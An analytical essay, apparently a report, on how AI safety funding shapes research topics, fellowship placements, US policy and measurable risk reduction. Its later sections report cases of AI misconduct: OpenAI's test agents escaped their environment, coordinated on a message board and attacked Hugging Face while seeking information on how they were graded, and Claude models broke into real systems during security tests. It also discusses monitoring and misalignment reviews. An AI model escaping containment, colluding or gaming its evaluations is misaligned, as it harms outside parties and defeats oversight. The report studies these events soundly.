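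The divide is real, but 51% of the 4,564 authors in their data with at least two papers had used keywords from both subjects, a sign of some contact. The keywords are a blunt measure, since a single ethics term is enough to classify a safety paper as mixed. The conference data also leave out the preprints and forum posts where a lot of AI safety work first appears.

Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding streams as one thing that keeps the communities apart, but they didn't record who paid for any of the papers. The network would look the same whether donors had drawn researchers out of ethics and into safety, or students who worried about extinction and students who worried about discrimination had chosen different supervisors long before they applied for a grant.

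Adding funders to the data would not be enough to show whether funding changes what researchers study. *Funding CRISPR* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Hornbostel and colleagues, 2022) linked funders to research on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Three of the four large US philanthropies it examined leaned towards CRISPR as a technology, while government agencies also funded basic research on how it works in bacteria. This shows that the funders had different preferences, but the scientists may have had the same interests before they applied.

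Influence can also run from researchers to funders. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines US military calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those related to AI. One fellowship advertised "blue sky" research but required it to serve "long-term national security needs". Researchers had a reason to describe their problems in military terms, while the military took many of its ideas about what AI could do from researchers' laboratories. Because the study didn't follow applicants, it can't show which of them changed topic.

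None of these counts compares how grantees' work changed after the grant with how the work of similar, unfunded applicants changed. Suppose, as an invented example, that people who win an AI safety grant go from writing 50% of their papers on the funder's favourite topic to writing 60%. Applicants who narrowly miss out go from 50% to 52%, and other researchers write 10% of their papers on it. A study that measured only the later shares would show a gap of 50 percentage points between grantees and other researchers. The grant caused 8 of those points, which is the grantees' 10-point rise minus the unsuccessful applicants' 2-point rise, and the other 42 would have been there without it.

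### What happened when AI safety money moved

Sudden changes in funding can partly make up for the lack of such a study. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a good one to examine because the Future Fund's grantees did nothing to cause it.

Delays in renewing NIH grants give some idea of what happens when researchers lose funding. Tham (2020) found that over the two years around such a delay, the affected laboratories cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the worst point. Most of the cuts fell on staff pay, and they were smaller when the scientist had other grants. FTX's grantees were worse off in one way, because they lost their funding permanently.

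Other donors covered part of the loss. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the area and raised its standards, but it also invited applications from people who had lost FTX money. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from FTX that year. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.16 million in November, and it kept working on AI risk. The Alignment Research Center, which had promised to return a $1.25 million FTX grant, also carried on, and its evaluation team later became METR. The Future Fund had offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that changed the fund's views on AI. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes.

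None of these projects returned to an earlier subject when the money disappeared, which suggests that FTX had mostly selected people who already cared about AI risk. But these are some of the best-known cases, and a student who lost a small grant and took a job in finance would have left little record. The replacement money also came from a donor with similar views, so these cases don't show what the grantees would have done without such a donor. And OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and interest in AI then grew so fast that the field might have kept its people even if FTX's grants had originally drawn them in.

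Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024 were smaller but affected particular topics. In June it said it would stop funding several areas. It didn't publish a full list, but other funders and grantees understood these areas to include research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and parts of the rationalist community. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, turned to its readers and other donors and kept operating. In 2025, Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund started a joint grant programme for research on digital sentience.

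Here again the researchers kept their interests and looked for other money. Good Ventures' exit probably reduced work on the subject for a time, since the new programme arrived about a year later, but it doesn't seem to have turned these researchers towards the topics Good Ventures still supported. Some may have left, or shelved projects that nobody heard about. Coefficient Giving has since said that the opportunities Good Ventures passes over have gradually shifted, which makes it hard for grantees to know which topics it will keep funding. Researchers might therefore avoid a subject before any donor has rejected it, and neither grant records nor closures would show this.

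Coefficient Giving, by contrast, was late to increase its funding for technical safety research, which went from too little to much more. In February 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research and planned to spend about $40 million on them. This is the closest equivalent in AI safety to an NIH competition. If Myers' results apply here, most applicants already worked near one of the 21 areas, and the winners then moved somewhat closer.

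The timing of Open Philanthropy's expansion makes its effect hard to measure. The NIH's unrelated budget limits affected applicants more or less by chance, but Open Philanthropy expanded in response to advances in AI that were attracting researchers anyway. Coefficient Giving says that AI progress has "significantly increased" the number of qualified people interested in safety. The Tactical Opportunities Fund also already existed, so the largest funder was partly following the field.

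Researchers can also choose a new topic after they are funded, as Redwood Research did with control. Redwood first concentrated on other methods, including interpretability, and switched to control in 2023, after it had already received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Control research has since spread to the UK's government-funded AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for keeping Redwood open, but there is no sign that it chose the subject.

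### How well the comparisons fit AI safety

Myers' price of $4 million for a 30% change in a scientist's work is almost certainly too high for AI safety. At that price, Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 would pay for such a change in about 88 scientists, yet Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written only on safety since 2020. Many of them have never had a grant from an AI safety donor, and came to the subject because it interested them or their employer. Those who did move for a grant probably cost much less than an NIH scientist, because a 24-year-old programmer, for example, has less to give up than someone with a laboratory full of equipment and decades of specialised training.

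AI safety has few donors, which should give researchers a good reason to adapt their work to those donors' interests. A biologist who ignores an NIH competition can still send the NIH a different idea, while an AI safety researcher who ignores Coefficient Giving's interests gives up access to most of the field's money. But many of these researchers could earn far more at a frontier lab, so a donor who asks for too large a change may lose them altogether.

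The NIH's effect faded after four or five years, but the effect of AI safety funding will probably fade less. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for some groups for most of a decade. A researcher who stays on a topic that long will build up skills and colleagues that make it hard to leave, so a donor's effect on that person's career could outlast the funding. The early evidence from FTX is no test of this, because FTX's grants lasted less than a year.

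Courses and policy briefings may change opinions more cheaply than research grants change topics, as the Manne course did. But the judges who took it came from both parties, and many had little background in economics, whereas people who apply for an AI safety course usually worry about AI already, which leaves less room to persuade them. The closest parallel would be a course for officials or engineers with no particular interest in AI risk.

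The evidence suggests that donors have mostly chosen among people already interested in AI risk and have moved some of them between neighbouring topics. Donors have probably had the most effect on researchers early in their careers. The Rockefeller case is closest to AI safety because it involved a dominant funder and a new field. Its historians had decades of hindsight and access to the foundation's archives, but they still couldn't agree on whether the foundation had created molecular biology or only helped it along.

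## Whether funding decides who gets the jobs

Donors seem to have moved researchers only between closely related topics, but they could still affect who does the work. A student learns about AI risk in a funded course, gets a mentor and a reference through a funded fellowship, and then applies to a lab, a think tank or a government office. According to the leverage argument, the job matters more than the grant because the person who holds it helps direct other people's money or authority for years.

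### From course to fellowship

Asya, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. BlueDot and MATS, two of its biggest grantees, work at opposite ends of the path into AI safety work. In 2022, the organisers of what became BlueDot's alignment course offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student. MATS is far more selective, and offered places in its summer 2026 fellowship to about 120 of about 2,200 applicants (MATS, 2026).

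MATS also costs much more per person. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute for each fellow, so 120 fellows cost $3.2 million before housing, meals, travel and staff. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3.38 million in funding towards two earlier cohorts.

The programmes advertise where their alumni go. The MATS figures below come from MATS's *We build the field of AI safety*. The others come from *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programmes by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters (2026).

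| Programme | Reported result |
|---|---|
| MATS | 79% of more than 700 alumni work in AI safety and security, and 10% have founded an organisation |
| BlueDot | 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months |
| LASR Labs, a London research fellowship | 90% of alumni have gone on to AI safety or security |
| Talos, a European policy fellowship | 70% of alumni (58 of 83), reported in an appeal for donations |

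These results overlap. Chris Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. Two programmes can count the same person's job as a success, so adding their totals would overstate how many people they have placed.

### What the 80% leaves out

Coefficient Giving repeated MATS's figure of 80% in a 2025 appeal for new donors. *MATS alumni impact analysis* breaks down a similar survey total from 2024. Of the alumni who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers may be living on a generous grant or on a few months of savings between jobs, so the combined 78% isn't an employment rate.

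Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share working on AI safety could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others did, to 90%, if all of them did. The newer figure of 79% may rest on better records, but MATS doesn't publish its method or response rate. BlueDot doesn't define an "impactful role" or say how many graduates its 25% figure is based on. Thomas-Walters found that only two of the 17 programmes published a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

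Better follow-up still wouldn't show who would have entered the field anyway. BlueDot's 2022 course is unusually helpful on this question because the organisers knew what participants were doing when they applied. Of the 342 participants, 18 worked on AI safety at that point and 123 did by early 2024, an increase of 105. But 85 of those 105 had already said they wanted such a career. The organisers think most of the other 20 wouldn't be in the field without the course.

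The course cost about £150,000 in total, or £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 is cheap, and the course may have helped some of the other 85 find work sooner. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, which could have drawn in some of the 20 without the course.

Coefficient Giving's own evidence comes from a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks. Asya reports that 60%, unprompted, named a programme the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups came first, at 25%. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had 20%, and MATS had only 2%, although it was much smaller then. If these answers are right, much of the influence on people's beliefs comes years before a fellowship, from friends and reading groups at university.

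But Coefficient Giving mostly surveyed people who had stayed in the field. Someone who joined a university group, found the arguments weak and left for another career had little chance of being included. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses the survey to argue that AI safety wouldn't have grown nearly as much without such programmes, though it also gives some credit to public interest in language models. 80,000 Hours isn't neutral, since it is one of these programmes and receives money from Coefficient Giving.

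A second problem, which surveys of alumni can't solve, is knowing what would have happened without the fellowship. Suppose a MATS fellow gets a job at a think tank. The fellowship has enlarged the field only if the fellow would otherwise have done something else and the think tank would otherwise have hired someone worse, or nobody. Thomas-Walters found no published evidence for any of the 17 programmes on what employers would otherwise have done.

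That side has become more important as the programmes have grown. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. MATS estimates that "a few thousand" people work full time on AI safety worldwide. Unless the field nearly doubles in a year, many of these fellows won't find jobs in it, and an extra fellow will often take a job that another fellow wanted. Senior people who can supervise fellows are much scarcer.

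Alumni's own explanations are consistent with this. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 people said the fellowship had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CVs, 24 said it had given them professional connections and 21 said they had gained a reference from a mentor. New skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger CV mostly moves one applicant ahead of another. A stronger CV does also save employers some work in finding good people.

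### Accepted and rejected applicants

One way to test this is to compare people whom a programme accepted with similar people whom it turned down. None of the 17 audited programmes has published such a comparison, although all of them score their applicants and keep their contact details. ML4Good, a training programme outside the audit, responded to the audit by publishing its impact assessment and said it would aim to make this comparison with its next cohort.

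One of the models Thomas-Walters recommends for these comparisons is a study of Dutch early-career research grants by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt. Researchers who scored just above the cut-off won more than twice as much funding over the following eight years as those just below it, although the two groups had been almost equally good. This was partly because the unsuccessful applicants stopped applying. If AI safety fellowships work the same way, a point or two on an application could decide who has a career in the field.

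Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied to the audit that the fellowship's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety faster, rather than to get jobs for people who would never have had one. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had evaluated MATS in detail several times but hasn't shared the evaluations publicly. When a commenter suggested choosing some fellows by lottery, Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, and that a weaker cohort would waste their time when powerful AI may be only a few years away.

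This is a fair objection to a lottery, but Thomas-Walters had proposed a much less disruptive approach, in which a programme uses its old application scores to compare what people just above and just below the cutoff are doing now. MATS's data suggest that those people are hard to tell apart. Across three cohorts, the information in applications explained only 8%, 26% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. The percentages would probably be higher if mentors had also rated rejected applicants, since fellows are a narrower group than applicants as a whole. They still make it doubtful that the last person admitted is much better than the first person refused.

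Rejected applicants often reapply, which creates another practical difficulty: some of those in a comparison group would later become fellows. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. This also suggests that many people who want to do this work don't give up after one rejection.

An organiser at ML4Good pointed out that comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off would miss the participants who achieve the most. The organiser's rough guess was that the best three participants in a cohort often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that nobody like them gets rejected.

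Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. If both are right, fellowships make the least difference to the people whose success the programs advertise most.

### What applicants believe

MATS's records also contain some of the best evidence on whether these programmes favour particular opinions. In its summer 2026 application, MATS asked people to rank risks from AI and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divided applicants into five groups by score and counted how many in each appeared on at least one mentor's ranked list, from which the offers came.

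| Agreement with the reference ordering | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 3.8% |
| Second | 438 | 5.3% |
| Third | 440 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 449 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 15.1% |

Applicants who agreed most were four times as likely to be ranked as those who agreed least. Years of involvement in AI safety predicted success less well than agreement did, and the number of kinds of involvement barely predicted it. In its analysis, MATS recommends keeping the agreement question because it takes little effort to use and screens applicants effectively.

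The table doesn't prove that MATS rejected people for their opinions. Applicants who know the field well may both give the expected answer and write better research proposals. The link was also weaker among applicants for empirical research who had reached the final stage, and even in the highest fifth about 85% weren't ranked. But a question with a reference answer can select for agreement even if everyone only wants to find people who have thought hard about the subject. A good researcher who thinks discrimination is a bigger danger than loss of control might well score badly.

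One critic inside the field complains instead that MATS now takes people who care too little about catastrophe. The critic claimed that half of a recent cohort couldn't have explained why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd disputed that but agreed that mentors increasingly want skill in machine learning and expect fellows to learn strategy on the job. So the programme's fellows may now differ more in their beliefs about catastrophe but less in their methods.

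Berger and Oehlsen say that Open Philanthropy deliberately funded people who disagreed with it and with each other. They mention its essay contest on AI risk, whose top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged the funder's thinking. The prize is good evidence that the funder will listen to outside critics, but it doesn't show whom the funder's grantees admit or hire.

### Chip export controls

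People who argue that donors can staff a government usually cite three cases in Washington. The earliest begins with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. In 2020, two CSET researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands should stop selling China the machines needed to make advanced chips.

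Several people from CSET then joined the Biden administration. Matheny took a senior technology post in the White House, Khan became a director at the National Security Council, and Tarun Chhabra, another CSET fellow, led the council's technology staff. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chipmaking machines and the most powerful AI chips.

The grant, the paper and the posts are on the public record, but the claim that the grant caused the controls is an inference, and only a moderately good one. President Trump's first administration had already pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of the most advanced chipmaking machine and had restricted the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. Matheny left for another job three months before the new rule. In 2021, a national commission on AI also recommended tighter controls on chipmaking machines. Matheny was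 a member, so its advice wasn't fully independent of CSET. CSET probably gave officials who already wanted controls a more precise idea of what to restrict.

Coefficient Giving claims less influence than its critics allege. In its 2025 list of successes, it credits CSET with compiling data on AI investment, semiconductors and governance, but doesn't mention export controls.

Part of the policy has since weakened. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip well above the earlier limits, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case. Restrictions remained on Nvidia's newest chips and on chipmaking machines. The machines were the main subject of the 2020 paper, so the part of the policy closest to CSET's work has lasted better.

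### RAND and the executive order

Matheny's new job was president of RAND, a large think tank that does much of its work for the US government. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that its staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND confirmed that its researchers, including Jeff Alstott, had taken part, and said that it existed to share expertise with policymakers.

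RAND is therefore known to have helped draft the order. Politico drew attention to the order's reporting rules, which required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of safety tests. These rules closely matched Open Philanthropy's concerns. But nobody has published a draft showing which sentences came from RAND, or how the order would have read without them. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House before the 2023 grants and would have had contacts there without Open Philanthropy's money. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser who worked on the order, had also come from CSET.

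Open Philanthropy's money doesn't seem to have dictated RAND's findings. Berger and Oehlsen point to a RAND paper which found that the language models of the time didn't substantially increase the risk of a biological attack, even though Open Philanthropy was worried about that risk. Open Philanthropy also funded the group behind a paper that suggested the opposite.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished the regulation that would have made the reporting permanent. The government's AI Safety Institute, set up just after the order, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, also uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, though it isn't clear that RAND chose that number.

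### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays technology specialists to work temporarily in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows. Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, had also worked at CSET. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and its policy towards licensing rules that would protect the leading AI companies. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and doesn't direct its fellows' work.

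The salaries and placements are documented, but their effects are almost entirely inferred. An office that asks for an AI specialist is probably already interested in AI, and a senator hears from many other people, so a fellow may change little. But an office with only one person who understands the technology may rely heavily on that person. A good test would compare the witnesses invited and amendments proposed by offices that got a fellow with those of offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Horizon, one of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters' audit, has published no such comparison for its applicants either.

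Little policy can be traced to Horizon's fellows. Federal licensing of advanced AI, the outcome critics feared, hasn't become law. Any lasting effect Horizon has had is more likely to be in the careers of former fellows who stayed in government.

The three cases involve some of the same people, so they shouldn't count as separate successes or separate scandals. Matheny connects CSET to RAND, and Zwetsloot connects CSET to Horizon. The cases suggest that Open Philanthropy's largest early bet on policy paid for a group of people who later became useful to an administration that wanted them. When the next administration didn't want them, they lost much of their influence over policy within days. Open Philanthropy's influence at OpenAI had similarly shrunk when richer investors arrived.

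### Jobs at the frontier labs

Berger and Oehlsen list AI companies alongside nonprofits and government offices as places where funded fellowships help people build careers. Coefficient Giving's appeal to donors also advertises alumni at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people in the field would count some of these jobs as failures.

Supporters want careful people involved when a lab decides how to test a model or whether to delay it. Critics answer that labs get skilled staff trained with charitable funding, along with a reputation for caring about safety. Government experience can be similarly useful to a lab. Chhabra, for example, went from the National Security Council to Anthropic, where he became head of national security policy in 2025.

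The available counts depend on which jobs the person counting objects to. In MATS's 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents said they worked on making AI more capable. From a quick check by eye, Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni of nine fellowships, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the explicit safety teams. Kidd has put the ratio of MATS alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs at eight to one, which implies a larger share in capabilities work than the survey found. None of these figures counts jobs on the labs' safety teams as objectionable, although some of the work those teams do, such as training on human feedback, also improves products.

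If MATS adds eight safety researchers for every extra capabilities researcher, it does more good than harm unless that one person does more damage than the eight can offset. Kidd argues that capabilities research already has so many people that one more adds little, and he guesses that one new safety researcher could make up for about 100 new capabilities researchers. Someone who thinks most safety work at labs merely helps them sell stronger models could believe that even eight new safety researchers don't make up for one new capabilities researcher, and conclude from the same data that MATS does more harm than good.

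Defenders also say the labs pay so well that they would have filled their capabilities jobs anyway. This is probably true, but then the labs would have filled most of their safety jobs too. Defenders can't dismiss the harm on these grounds and still give a programme full credit for the benefit. They would need to argue that its alumni behave differently from the people the labs would otherwise have hired, for instance by reporting a problem that others would ignore or by resigning over it. There are a few well-known resignations, but nobody has compared alumni with their colleagues in this way.

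### More people or fewer opinions

A funded fellowship programme could both enlarge the field and narrow it, and the number of placements can't show how much it does of each. Employers have some of the missing information, because when they hire a fellow they know who came second and whether they would otherwise have hired that person or left the job empty. The programmes are adding people the field needs if good jobs stay open for months when no alumni apply. If the runner-up was just as able but came from outside the usual programmes, the fellowship mainly decided which of two people got the job.

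MATS could test whether it selects for opinions by comparing applicants with equally strong research records. If those who disagreed with its ranking of risks were less likely to get in, it is filtering by opinion and not only by ability. It could then ask accepted and narrowly rejected applicants to rank the risks again 18 months later. If the fellows had moved towards MATS's ranking and the others hadn't, the fellowship would be changing opinions as well as selecting for them. MATS already has the first set of answers, from about 2,200 people.

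## Whether the funded work lowers the risk

Donors can pay for good researchers, and those researchers can get good jobs, without making AI any safer. A grant lowers the risk only if four things happen. The recipient has to produce something useful, such as a test, an investigation or a draft law. Someone with power over AI models has to take it up. They then have to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, and that change has to prevent harm.

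Funded work lowers the risk only if every step between the grant and the outcome succeeds. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of producing a good test, a 60% chance that labs then use it, a 30% chance that the results change a decision and a 20% chance that the new decision prevents serious harm. The chance that all four happen is 3.2%. Raising the first probability to 100% would increase this to 3.6%, while doubling the last to 40% would increase it to 6.5%. A funder therefore has the most to gain from improving the later steps, but those are the hardest to observe.

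The table grades the evidence for four of the better-documented results. "Strong" means public documents establish the step, "moderate" means there is some direct evidence, and "weak" means the case rests mainly on timing or plausibility.

| Result | Output | Adoption | Changed behaviour | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench and LAB-Bench | Strong | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Investigation of OpenAI's agents | Strong | Strong | Weak | None |
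| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Strong | Strong | Moderate | None |
| California's SB 53 | Strong | Strong | Moderate | None |

The last column is empty partly because nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen. Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but nobody has shown that any of the funded work made them rarer.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Coefficient Giving supported two tests of AI models. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which a model has to find a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden piece of text. LAB-Bench consists of questions about practical biology, such as how to read a figure or plan a laboratory procedure. Coefficient Giving says that national AI safety institutes have adopted both tests and that evaluators use them before models are released, but it doesn't say how much weight evaluators gave to the scores.

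A score can change a lab's behaviour if the lab has promised to add safeguards above a certain level of danger. OpenAI has such levels, and GPT-5 reached "High" for biological and chemical misuse. Coefficient Giving mentions this classification in the same appeal to donors, but doesn't claim that LAB-Bench led to it. Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, but there is no public sign that Cybench, rather than Anthropic's own tests, prompted the decision.

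Knowing about a danger also doesn't reduce it. In a survey that Coefficient Giving cites, experts and experienced forecasters estimated that an AI model as good as top virologists at certain laboratory problems would make the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic five times as high by 2028. Models reached some of those abilities within months. The test that showed this was useful only if somebody then restricted the models or made dangerous biology harder in some other way.

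Somebody would probably have built similar tests without the grants. Hacking competitions already publish their puzzles, and labs have commercial reasons to know whether their models can break into computers. The grants most likely produced public tests sooner and gave outsiders a way to compare models from different labs. If similar tests would otherwise have arrived a year later, the grants provided an extra year of better measurement when models were much less capable. That may have prevented little harm, although later tests could build on the earlier ones.

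Tests also become too easy as AI models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do without more hard tasks. A test may give useful results for only a year or two, so donors have to keep paying for new ones if they want to keep measuring AI's abilities.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

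In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), the agents were looking for information about how OpenAI was grading them. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate.

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI didn't pay them, according to a statement quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Donors paid for much of the capacity to do the work, since Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI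 IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

The investigators' report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, which came out the same day (Fortune, 2026). About 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own environment, had worked together on a message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board in late May, and that the company then missed several chances to stop them. Outsiders are most useful for findings like this, because a company has an obvious reason to play down warnings it missed.

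It is harder to show that the investigation changed what labs did. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. But the incidents would probably have prompted this without the investigators' 91-page report. Anthropic published its list of improvements on August 31, five days after the report, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as changes from the past month, so most of them must have begun before anyone outside OpenAI could read the findings.

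Without the donors' money, the public would still have had OpenAI's account and a technical timeline from Hugging Face. OpenAI could also have hired a security company. It would know how to trace a break-in, but would probably know less about why the models had cooperated, and OpenAI would have been paying it. The grants therefore seem to have bought a fuller and more credible account of an incident the public already knew about.

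The investigation covered June 26 to July 13. Within weeks, other cases came to light, including one in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had set the terms of access, and critics objected that it could take credit for an independent investigation while limiting what the investigators could see. One critic wanted companies to give outside investigators the same access and editorial freedom that US investigators get after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues said that, apart from exceptions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the period they examined, but such a short period at one company can't establish how often such incidents happen.

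### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic are better evidence because they assess the risk itself, and because one led to the discovery of something Anthropic had missed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks from its models between February and July. One of these is misalignment, which means models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. In the report, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards had a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe if it was wrong about the models' aims.

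In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

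Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or stopped its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions in response to its comments. It is a good sign that Anthropic allowed harsh criticism to appear, but readers had to rely on its willingness to do so.

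This is awkward for anyone who says that safety work has already made AI much less dangerous. An invented example shows why. Suppose the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe is 1%. Without safety work, such a model would have a 40% chance of being misaligned and nothing would stop it. Safety work halves the chance of misalignment and also stops half of the misaligned models. If models later become capable enough that the 1% rises to 90%, the numbers look like this:

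| Chance that the model is capable enough | Risk with safety work | Risk without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points |
| 90% | 9% | 36% | 27 points |

A reviewer could reasonably call both risks in the top row low, so the low risk in 2026 is compatible with safety work having cut the risk to a quarter or having done almost nothing. The risk also won't stay low if that depends on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe. In the bottom row, the same safety work would prevent 90 times as much risk but still leave a 9% chance of catastrophe.

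Even the judgment about capabilities is less certain than it sounds. In June, METR couldn't find an upper limit for Mythos 5, one of the main models covered by the August report. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic itself says that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models get larger.

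None of this shows that safeguards are useless, but a period without a catastrophe isn't evidence that they work, since there may have been no threat for them to stop. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters for chemical and biological requests, according to ai.rud.is. No catastrophe followed, so we can't infer how much protection the filter gave from the absence of one while it was working.

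### What outside review added

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. It found a fourth, from January, because staff collecting records for METR in August noticed a set that the first search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

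Here the work fairly clearly made a difference. Anthropic might have noticed the missing records eventually, but it found them when it did because an outsider, METR, had asked to see them. METR didn't need to read anything to have this effect. The benefit was modest, since the break-in had happened months earlier and the wider search mostly confirmed that there were no others like it.

METR has also caught mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff for the assessment and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. After considering later evidence, including its own tests, METR accepted that the risk was very low.

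In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about something more important, whether its models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the models Anthropic had in July plausibly had, though it considered the risk of catastrophe from them low. In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating but found serious problems with the case for it or with a related judgment. METR hasn't yet had to tell Anthropic publicly that a model is too dangerous, which would be a much harder test of its influence.

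METR had much more access for the November review than for the October one. Anthropic had announced on October 15 that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk team, and had given up its veto over their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Readers therefore often can't judge whether METR's conclusions were right.

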